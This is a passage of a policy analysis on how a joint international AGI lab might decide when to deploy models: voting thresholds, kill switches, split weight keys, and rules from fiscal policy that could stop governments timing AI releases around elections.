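These cases may also understate the political pressure for an early release. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing with each other and with Chinese developers, so they already wanted to release quickly, and the government slowed them down. A joint lab with no close rival would have less commercial reason to hurry. Pressure for speed would be more likely to come from its members, much as the Pentagon pushed for wider use of Claude.

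The use of national law is more directly comparable. If the joint lab's computers were in the United States, an American government could try to apply the same export controls to the lab, whatever share of the votes that government held under the treaty. Anthropic had to exclude its foreign employees from the models. A similar order to a joint lab could shut out partner governments' scientists and the officials who oversee the lab. It is uncertain whether American courts would accept such an order, but in June the models went offline long before a court could decide.

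The members would also have trouble judging whether the order was justified. In 2026 the public saw neither the letter nor the full evidence behind it, and learned most of what it knew from the company and leaks. Partner governments could expect to see more than the public, but only if the United States shared its intelligence.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models, usually before their release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind in the world. Its access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies, most of them American. In the weeks before Fable launched in June, AISI was still helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

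On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials told the *Financial Times* that it pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

A Politico report on 24 September suggested that the White House was at least partly responsible. Its cybersecurity office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked why, a senior American official began, "Because they're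 American companies", and added that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the official's account if the Americans had finished their own tests first. The British government played down the dispute and stressed that it was still working closely with the United States and both companies.

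Security is one argument for testing in the United States first, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is safer if fewer people have it until the flaws are fixed. But the same model can find flaws in British networks, so Britain has as much reason to want early warning. AISI had already helped to test American models, so an unexplained fear of leaks is not a strong reason to make it wait.

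The official's reason would fail the capture test in a joint lab because it depends on where the developer is based. In this case the United States was making ordinary use of its national power, since it had not agreed to share the decision with Britain. Britain could complain, but it had no treaty right to the models, whereas the Quebec Agreement had given it a formal right of consent.

How long Britain waits also depends on the American testing body, CAISI, which has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reported that in September CAISI had no permanent director and only a few dozen technical staff to test a growing number of models. If American testers fall behind, British testers must wait longer or see a model only after its release, even if nobody in Washington wants to exclude them.

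The request came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week to propose common global standards for AI, with AISI in a leading role. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between other countries. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain had the money and experts to run independent tests, but it could not offer those tests to other countries without access to models that American companies controlled.

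A testing institute would be of limited use to a smaller member of a joint lab unless that member had a right to receive each model at the same time as the largest member. If the largest member tested first, the others would have to either vote based on its results or ask for a delay to run their own tests. If they asked for a delay, the largest member could blame them for holding up the release.

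## Who could force or block deployment under a proposed joint AGI project

A joint project could give partner governments the formal vote on deployment that Britain lacked in 2026. Under Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", either the United States could release a model alone or four allies could block its release, depending on how members settle a few unclear voting rules.

### An unfinished proposal

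The philosopher William MacAskill published the plan in January 2026 as work in progress. He does not intend to take the research further but wanted to give critics something concrete. He tentatively thinks that an international project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of AI that far exceeds human abilities. His main worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since writing the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

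The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill left out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

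Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and equity determines votes.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers, including other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without the project's permission nor attacked a member. The plan promises these countries a share of the profits and access to some models, but it lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. This suggests that the 10% of equity reserved for them carries no votes. But the plan also gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is correct only if all the equity carries votes.

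Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over relatively few decisions. This arrangement is meant to make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

Major decisions, including "when to deploy a model", need two thirds of the votes. The plan's summary also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this second requirement. The omission may be an oversight, but it greatly changes who could force or block a release.

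### What the votes alone would allow

Under the draft treaty, the United States could block any release, because everyone else together holds at most 48% of the votes. The support it would need to force a release depends on who buys the 23% of equity for sale and whether the reserved 10% is voted. In the table, each percentage point of equity is one vote.

| Buyers of the 23% | Reserved 10% | Total votes | Two thirds | American share | Votes needed from others |
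|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Votes | 100 | 66.7 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | Does not vote | 90 | 60.0 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Companies | Votes | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | Does not vote | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | None |

In the first case, the nine founders together have 67 votes, only a third of a vote more than they need. If one ally with more than a third of a vote refused, the remaining founders would need votes from other countries.

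In the last two cases, the United States needs no allies. Suppose that companies and individuals hold c points of equity, and that r of the reserved points vote. The total number of votes is then 90 + r − c, and the United States has two thirds of them when

c ≥ 12 + r

If all the reserved shares are voted, companies and individuals must hold at least 22 of the 23 points for sale. If none are voted, they need only 12 points, just over half of those for sale.

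Unsold shares would have the same effect if nobody could vote with them. MacAskill would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States might start with two thirds of the votes and fall below that share only as other countries bought in. The order of these sales is not on his list of major decisions, so an American government could sell to companies first and keep its two-thirds share for longer. While it had that share, it could also amend the treaty or exclude a country that wanted to buy in, because both are major decisions.

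These figures assume that major decisions require two thirds of the equity that can vote. If the treaty instead required two thirds of all equity, the result could be almost the opposite. Suppose companies held all 23 points and the reserved shares did not vote. The founders would hold the only votes, 67 in total, and would need 66.7 to pass a major decision, so any ally with more than a third of a vote could block it.

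If every equity holder votes, a group needs more than 33.3 votes to block a release, and the eight allies among the founders have only 15. The United States could therefore approve a release despite the objections of every other founder if the remaining countries supported it.

### What four founders could do

The second condition in the plan's summary would give the allies much more power. A release would need the approval of six founders, and any four could block it, however little equity they held. The four chip-supplying countries could therefore block a release together. The Five Eyes countries could not force one without a sixth founder's support.

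MacAskill does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1% of the investment, so New Zealand would not get one, but its refusal would still count as much as Germany's under the founders' condition.

An ally that wanted to delay a release until after its own election would need three other founders to refuse too. If each founder holds an election every four years and the dates are unrelated, four or more would be in the six months before an election only about 2% of the time. But EU governments sometimes seem to wait for one another's elections, so an ally might find partners that had no election approaching. The United States could block the release with its own votes.

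The United States would need five allies to force an early release. It could approach them one at a time and offer them earlier access or contracts for their companies.

### What counts as deployment

The draft treaty does not define deployment, and the definition could matter more than the voting threshold. If members class a step as deployment, it needs two thirds of the votes. Otherwise the United States, which holds a simple majority of the votes, can approve it alone.

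| Step | Reason to call it deployment | Reason to call it something else |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's researchers use a new model | It does real work and may help build its successor | Nobody outside the lab has access |
| A member's armed forces try it | A government is using the system | The lab can describe the use as a test |
| Selected customers get a preview | They may come to rely on it | The general launch has not happened |
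| The lab gives a released model new powers | It can now do things it could not do before | Members have already approved the model |

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 could be classed as either a trial or a step that needs a full vote. An American government could choose the first label if it wanted a similar launch before an election, or the second if it wanted an excuse for delay.

The draft does not specify who would settle the argument. The list of major decisions does not include classification, so the United States could claim that its simple majority was enough. Its partners would have little chance of overturning that claim, because enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty are both major decisions. The United States could therefore block a ruling against itself and any later amendment that defined deployment more broadly.

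Internal use is the most worrying gap. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project directly controlled by the US government and points out that a catastrophe could begin during training or internal use. Someone might steal the model or misuse it from inside the project, or the system might speed up AI research so much that people could no longer monitor it reliably. Her proposed board of technical experts would have to approve new training runs and any expansion of a system's permissions. These decisions would cover much internal use without requiring agreement on what deployment means.

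One of MacAskill's main reasons for a joint project is that a developer without close rivals could slow down when AI systems are rapidly accelerating AI research. He thinks that even a pause of a few months then could be hugely valuable. But his list of major decisions does not include a pause, so the United States could decide alone whether to continue during the period when the plan is supposed to do the most good.

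The allies would have one opportunity to close this gap, when members vote on the project's responsible scaling policy. The project must follow this policy, which ties further development to stronger safety measures, and adopting it requires a supermajority. Allies with enough votes to block adoption could demand that the policy cover internal use and pauses.

The draft also does not specify the majority needed to withdraw a model after release. If a simple majority were enough, the United States could switch off a service its partners depended on. If withdrawal counted as a major decision, a minority could keep a dangerous system running.

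### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes safeguards in addition to votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures are meant to prevent defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project had built AGI.

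It is unclear whether one government could use the switches without the others. If it could, a small founder would have more power over a release through the switches than through the vote, where it needs three partners. Before an election, it could cite a security problem and shut the data centres down for two weeks. If all nine founders had to agree, the United States could refuse, so the switches would not protect anyone against the United States.

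Whether a shutdown is reversible also matters, because a temporary one would be an easy way to delay a launch. A government would be unlikely to destroy billions of dollars' worth of shared equipment to move a date by two weeks, but it might do so to stop a takeover. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared switches, and he mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy about 22% of the chips, so they could slow the project but not stop it.

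The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, if this is technically feasible. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which can divide the key to the encrypted weights. For six of nine founders, the project would choose a formula

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

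where s is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder receives the value of f at a different x. Any six of these values determine the whole formula, and therefore the key, just as two points determine a straight line. With the special arithmetic that the method uses, five values reveal nothing about the key.

Splitting the key among the founders would make up for the draft treaty's lack of a founders' condition. Even if the United States had two thirds of the votes, it would need parts of the key from five allies. Any four founders could block a release by withholding their parts, without having to win a legal argument about what counts as deployment.

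However, six of the eight allies could also decrypt the model without American consent. They would have no legal right to deploy it against an American vote, but half of the project's computing power would be on their territory. The American veto would therefore depend on the treaty, without the technical enforcement that the encryption would give the allies' veto.

Encryption of this kind protects stored copies best. A lab needs the weights in usable form to train or run a model, so once the founders unlocked a model for research, the lab might be able to offer it to customers from the same machines. The encryption would control each later stage only if the project kept those uses technically separate.

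Belfield describes a stricter mechanism in his separate proposal for controlling chips. The chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party had given cryptographic approval, which he compares to "distributing a veto". Any one party could therefore block the run. The mechanism would be poorly suited to delaying a launch by a few weeks, because it applies before the model exists, but it would let a government that feared a new model prevent its training.

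### A political board with expert advisers

*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European lab without a dominant member. Its first members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders, with the exact threshold to be negotiated. At the original CERN, each member state has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

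A board of national political representatives would control the lab. CFG prefers them to scientists, industry leaders or EU staff because AI is becoming a geopolitical issue and because it thinks a board that looked neutral would invite backdoor influence. The World Bank's experience supports only part of this argument. Government representatives already sat on the Bank's board, yet much of the political influence on payments seems to have bypassed them, so putting politicians on a lab's board would not by itself prevent backdoor influence.

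CFG would limit the political board to high-stakes strategic questions and leave daily decisions to the lab's leadership. Two independent expert boards would advise the politicians, one on whether the lab was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The scaling and deployment board could help the leadership write a framework that set stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The political board would approve this framework, and the scaling and deployment board and the lab's security director could then make sure staff followed it.

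Under this system, politicians would settle the conditions for release before they knew which model or election those conditions would affect. A government could still pressure the people who judged whether a model met them. CFG also expects that the stakes of a large release may eventually justify more oversight, and it suggests agreeing in advance on what would trigger that oversight. Governments that wanted a say over release dates would have reason to push for a low trigger.

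Under the blueprint, the lab would publish the weights of safer models, license riskier ones to qualified companies in return for research funding, and run the most dangerous ones itself. Licensing a model instead of publishing it could benefit a member whose large software company qualified for a licence, since smaller rivals would lose free access. CFG warns that countries with too much influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. Licensing decisions would create a similar temptation.

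### An American decision with allies consulted

Belfield expects the US government to keep the final decision in his allied project, because the alternatives he considered could all produce deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. Those alternatives were unanimous decisions, one vote for each country, and votes weighted partly by money, as at the World Bank.

Allies would still have some influence because the United States needs their resources. ASML in the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Britain and Canada have many skilled AI researchers. Together these countries could threaten to start a rival project, but Belfield thinks they would much rather join an American one. The East Asian allies also depend on the United States for defence against China.

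An ally's threat to leave would be strongest when the project was raising money for its next computing cluster and weakest just before a launch, because by then the project would already have trained the model on computers in the United States. An ally that objected only to the release date would be in much the same position as Britain in July 1945.

Belfield argues that including allies would still improve decisions, because the United States would have to share and discuss its evidence with them. An American government would find it harder to hide serious safety problems from its partners. But this would protect less against launching a few weeks early or delaying briefly before an election, because an ally would be unlikely to leave a huge project over a few weeks. Of the three designs, this one would give American elections the most direct influence on deployment.

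### Why the authors want governments in charge

All three authors think that leaving the decision to companies would be worse in important ways. Belfield points out that competitors, shareholders and limited cash push companies to deploy quickly, while other people bear part of the risk. He ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The Centre for Future Generations argues that voters can hold national representatives accountable for strategic decisions, so companies should advise the lab but not control it.

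MacAskill limits votes to countries to make his plan more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. He also expects democracies to compromise more readily than authoritarian states. He argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be below 0.1%.

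That argument works when every founder has an equal vote. If votes are allocated by equity, the American president holds 52% of them, so the other eight leaders cannot outvote a bad president on ordinary decisions. The founders' condition would restore some of that protection for major decisions, but the draft treaty omits it.

The argument is also weaker for elections than for dictatorship. Few democratic leaders wish to become dictators, but all of them represent parties that face voters, so adding more democracies does not dilute electoral motives in the same way. It helps mainly because their elections usually fall on different dates, and that protection is weakest when one government can decide without the others.

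## Rules that could limit capture

The founders of a joint lab can limit a member government's power over release dates as an election approaches. Economists have tested similar limits on budgets. Their results suggest that rules can restrain a government that wants to rush a release but are much less likely to restrain one that wants to delay it.

### What fiscal rules achieve

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. Some American states can carry a deficit into the next year, while others have strict "no-carry" rules against it. In *Do fiscal rules dampen the political business cycle?*, Rose (2006) found that spending rose before elections and fell afterwards in states that could carry a deficit over, but found no such pattern in the no-carry states.

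Evidence from whole countries is similar but less firm. In 77 democracies between 1984 and 2015, budgets worsened around elections where fiscal rules were weak or absent, and showed no clear change where they were strong. Strong rules had features such as a firm legal basis, outside monitoring, formal enforcement and exceptions defined in advance. However, the direct test of whether stronger rules changed the effect of elections was inconclusive, and for much of the period many countries had no rule. Strong rules also made no visible difference in new democracies, so they may not limit capture if voters judging their first AI launches behave like voters in a new democracy.

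Governments also adapt to fiscal rules. *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles* (López-Villavicencio and Oriola, 2025) studied EU countries and their regions from 1995 to 2022. It found that strong rules tended to hold back spending before elections, but governments cut taxes instead, especially when the incumbent was running again. Governments can also keep total spending the same but change what they spend it on. *State Fiscal Rules and Composition Changes in Public Spending before the Election* found that before elections for governor, American states moved money away from education and towards prisons, security and welfare.

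The Federal Reserve notes that state balanced budget rules typically cover operating budgets but not capital budgets. A joint lab that restricted only public launches would leave a similar gap, because a minister could ask for a "preview" for selected customers instead.

Fiscal rules seem to do little to stop governments from delaying tax increases. *The Political Timing of Tax Policy* (Chang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined petrol and corporate income taxes in the American states, using a method fixed before the analysis. It found that states were less likely to increase these taxes in an election year, and found no evidence that balanced budget rules made a difference. This makes sense because a balanced budget rule limits government borrowing but does not set the timing of unpopular taxes. A joint lab would need a separate rule for members that postpone releases.

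### Publishing reasons and votes

Openness might work where numerical limits fail, because it makes manipulation less rewarding. In the model in *The Political Budget Cycle is Where You Can't See It* (Alt and Lassen, 2005), governments borrow before elections because voters notice better services but not the debt that pays for them. Borrowing wins fewer votes when voters are more likely to see the debt before they vote.

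Alt and Lassen scored 19 rich democracies on 11 questions about their budget procedures, including how far they justified their decisions and let outsiders verify the figures. Japan scored 0 and New Zealand 11. Between 1989 and 1998, deficits in the less transparent countries had an election cycle of 0.54% to 0.69% of GDP a year, while those in the more transparent countries had none. The cycle was about half the size of a typical annual change in the budget balance. The journal version, *Transparency, Political Polarization, and Political Budget Cycles in OECD Countries* (2006), reports the same pattern.

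Openness may not cause the smaller cycles, since governments with nothing to hide could be the ones that choose open procedures. Alt and Lassen left that problem to later work. Their result came from rich countries in the 1990s, but *Does transparency mitigate the political budget cycle?* also found smaller cycles under greater transparency, using data from 1970 to 2014 that included 99 developing countries.

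A joint lab could publish its testing schedule, the reasons for each release decision and how every member voted. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that AI developers write a record before they act on any important decision. The record would name the decision-maker and include the evidence and any challenges. The public would get a summary, while an outside supervisor would see everything, including challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without fear of punishment.

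The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions and favouritism could affect the earlier ones. At the World Bank, much of the apparent favouritism was in project preparation and payments, so a list of board votes would not reveal it.

A government could get round the record by making an unrecorded phone call, or by giving a respectable reason for timing that suits its election. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record only makes people explain themselves, and that accountability also requires consequences. For example, a serious accident could trigger a public review of the decision that led to it.

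Publicity is less useful against delay. A government loses votes when people learn about hidden debt, but a minister who blocks an AI system that voters fear wants them to know. A joint lab could publish the evidence immediately and the ministers' votes some months later, which would give ministers less reason to perform for voters. But this would also keep a reckless vote shortly before an election hidden until after it.

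### Banning decisions before elections

A ban on release decisions shortly before a member's election is meant mainly to prevent rushed releases. Britain and Australia already have conventions of this kind for their own governments. The UK Government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) keeps ministers in charge and lets essential business continue, but asks them to be cautious about starting anything long-term. *General election 2024* (2024), a note by the law firm DWF, quotes the instruction to postpone decisions that a new government might want to reconsider, including large or contentious contracts.

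UK pre-election periods are short. The Government Communication Service's *General Election guidance* (2024) gives a start date of 25 May, 40 days before the election on 4 July. For local elections, the UK Government's *May 2024 Elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* (2024) advises special care in the three weeks before polling day.

A joint lab would have to observe every member's window. With nine members on unrelated four-year cycles, as before, and a ban that starts w months before each election, the chance that at least one member is in its window is

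1 − (1 − w/48)⁹

The table shows the share of time the lab would be unable to make a release decision, and how long the average closure would last if overlapping windows were counted as one.

| Ban before each election | Share of time closed | Average closure |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 70% | 11 months |
| Three months | 44% | 4 months |
| 40 days | 22% | 6 weeks |
| Three weeks | 12% | 3 weeks |

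A six-month ban would leave the lab less than four months in an average year to make release decisions. If American congressional elections counted too, the ban would be in force 74% of the time.

A 40-day ban is tolerable but leaves most of the temptation in place. At the slowest of the later forgetting rates that Findley cites, a launch 40 days before the vote keeps about 95% of its weight on polling day, so a government would lose very little by scheduling the launch just before the ban begins.

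Australia's caretaker rules show how easily a government could get around a ban that covers only decisions. The *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, applies from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. It covers making decisions but not announcing them, and says that there is no "pre-caretaker period". Under similar rules, a joint lab could approve a model the day before the caretaker period and launch it during the campaign, so a ban would have to cover the launch as well.

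A fixed window could make a rush worse. If the testers expected to finish two weeks into a three-month ban, the lab could either cut two weeks of testing and launch before the ban began, or wait 11 weeks after the tests were complete. A government that wanted the launch could then cite the 11-week delay as a reason to cut the tests.

The ban would also give an automatic postponement to any government that wanted one, and a prime minister who could call an early election could choose when the delay began. Members would need an exception for urgent releases, such as a model that could find security flaws during a cyberattack. Australia allows major decisions that cannot wait, usually after the minister has consulted the opposition, but the opposition does not have to agree. The Australian conventions are not legally binding, and they depend on judgement and restraint that nine governments might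 not share.

### Asking one member to step aside

Recusal, in which a member with a private interest does not vote, could restrain both rushing and delay without closing the lab to everyone. With six-month windows, only about one member in nine would sit out at any time, on average.

Australia has a similar convention for foreign affairs. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that a caretaker government normally defers international negotiations or attends as an observer. If it has to take part fully, it should warn the other countries that the incoming government must authorise the outcome, or it can seek the opposition's agreement to its position. Seeking the opposition's agreement would suit a joint lab, because a deployment date that both main parties support is unlikely to have been chosen to help either of them win the election.

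Recusal works badly when one member holds a very large share of the votes. Suppose the United States held 52 of 100 votes and a release needed two thirds. If the requirement stayed at 66.7 votes while the United States sat out, no release could pass, so recusal would amount to a veto. If the requirement fell to two thirds of the remaining 48 votes, the allies could release a model with 32 votes and without American consent. No American government is likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

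Smaller members could get round the recusal rule by asking a friendly member to vote as they would have, and offering to do the same in return. Recusal for industrial interests is even harder to design. A general-purpose AI system could threaten companies in every member country, so a strict rule might leave no member able to vote. The lab would need a measure of unusual exposure, such as the share of a country's jobs in the affected industry, and someone other than the governments to apply it.

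### Fixing the conditions in advance

The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would have politicians approve the release conditions in advance, which should limit both rushing and delay. A joint lab could go further and release a model automatically, a set number of days after it achieved the agreed test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to stock exchange trading halts, which take effect at a level fixed in advance and were "written when everyone was calm".

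Release rules would have the same drawback that Potrafke (2023) describes for fiscal rules, which help politicians keep a commitment but reduce their flexibility. A budget rule can prevent useful spending in a recession. A release rule could allow the release of a model with a danger nobody had thought to test for, or hold back a useful one because it failed a test that no longer mattered. AI changes quickly, so members would have to revise the conditions often, and each revision could come shortly before an election in a member country.

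A narrow exception clause would help. It could let members depart from the deployment conditions only by a larger majority than usual and with written reasons. Members could also make any change to the conditions apply only to models that the lab had not yet started to test, so that a government could not lower the standard for the model it wanted to launch.

Governments could still put pressure on the testers, but secure jobs would make that harder. *Political Budget Cycles and the Civil Service* found that highway spending by American states followed the election cycle when politicians handed out government jobs as patronage, but evened out under a civil service system. The founders could go further and leave the whole release decision to an independent body, although that would raise stronger doubts about accountability.

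Fixed conditions also would not protect a joint lab from national law, such as the export controls that the United States used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### How many members must agree

A larger required majority makes it harder for a few governments to force a release but easier for a few to block one. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, quoted by Forethought, write that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted.

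An invented example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Nine members have one vote each. On any proposal, each member independently has a 20% chance of having a private reason to vote the wrong way, and otherwise follows the evidence.

| Votes needed for release | A bad release passes | A good release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
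| 9 of 9 | Almost never | 87% |

If good and bad proposals are equally common, raising the threshold from five votes to six is worthwhile only when a bad release does more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. For a move from six to seven, it must do more than 64 times as much harm. The risk of a catastrophe could justify requiring seven votes, but an ordinary product launch could not. If members trade favours, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and at thresholds of six or seven, bad releases and blocked good ones both become more likely than the table shows.

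The lab could set different voting thresholds for different decisions. It could require seven votes to publish a model's weights and five to offer a service from its own machines. Three members could then suspend that service for two weeks, and a majority would have to approve any extension. These rules would make it harder to block a release when mistakes are easiest to correct, while still giving a worried minority a way to act.

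Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. But ministers, unlike flight controllers, face voters. If any one minister could stop a service, a government could suspend it for the length of an election campaign. Governments that wanted to deploy quickly would instead try to have a risky step classed as reversible. Even a real power to switch a service off may be hard to use once hospitals or armed forces depend on it.

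### Deadlines for objections

A deadline limits how long a small group can hold up a release. At Intelsat, some decisions needed less support after 60 days. A joint lab could let three members delay a release at first, but require five to continue the delay.

A 60-day delay would be too long, because a government with an election 50 days away could use it to postpone deployment until after the vote. Two weeks would give members time to raise a real concern without covering most of a campaign. To extend the delay, members would have to identify a specific risk and a test that could show whether it is real.

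A government could still raise one objection after another, or ask for another study before the time limit began. The lab could require members to raise all their objections together, unless new evidence appeared. To keep requests for studies from postponing the time limit, it could fix the start date when testing began, but then a delay in the tests would leave members less time to examine the results. A short deadline also helps a powerful member that wants to rush, since it only has to wait for the objections to expire.

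### Opt-outs and compensation

A member that wants to protect an industry may stop blocking a release if it can keep the model out of its own market. After the EU let governments refuse GM crops at home, some stopped opposing cultivation elsewhere. An opt-out would be harder to enforce for AI than for crops, but it could cover a service that the lab licensed separately in each country.

Opt-outs don't prevent rushing and might encourage it. A cautious government that keeps a model out of its own country might stop opposing its release elsewhere, even though an accident or cyberattack abroad could still harm its people. Opt-outs are therefore safer for disputes about jobs and markets than for disputes about catastrophic risk.

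Compensation addresses the same motive and lets the release go ahead everywhere. In the first section's invented example, a member would gain 1 unit from a release while its software industry lost 3. If the other members promised to pay 80% of the industry's measured loss, the member would come out 1 − 3 + 2.4 = 0.4 units ahead and could vote for the release. The others would keep 16.6 of their 19 units.

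Paying compensation after the release, based on audited losses, would leave less room for exaggeration than bargaining before the vote. But auditors would struggle to separate the effect of one model from an existing decline, and a government might do little to help its companies adapt if it were paid for their losses. Compensation also does little about elections, because a minister who fears headlines about job losses in the last week of a campaign gains nothing from a payment the following year.

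### Whether elected governments should choose the date

Most of these rules could be criticized as undemocratic. Releasing a powerful AI system could affect citizens more than almost any law, so voters should be able to remove the people who decide on it. If the ministers who wrote the release conditions have since left office, voters cannot punish anyone for the result. The objection is especially strong against a ban on releases before elections, because it takes the decision away from governments when voters are paying the most attention.

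This objection is strong against handing the entire decision to experts but weaker against limits on timing. Governments can set the conditions for release, vote on exceptions and answer for the consequences without being free to schedule a release two weeks before an election. PM&C explains that Australia's convention exists partly because a government without a sitting parliament cannot be held to account in the normal way. Voters can still punish the government on polling day, but by then they may have seen only the launch and not the effects of shortened tests.

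National elections also make a government answerable only to its own citizens. If Germany rushed a model's release before a German election and the model caused harm in Canada, Canadians could not vote the German government out. A timing rule that both countries had accepted in advance might protect them better.

The reply has limits too, because applying any rule takes judgement. Someone has to decide whether an unusual test result meets the conditions, and ministers may blame the rule for a decision they privately wanted, much as EU governments could let the Commission take the blame for maize 1507. In an emergency, the responsible choice may be to break the rule. Members could allow this by a recorded vote, provided every government voting for it published its reasons the same day. A minister could then still change the date before an election, but would have to defend the change before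 people voted.
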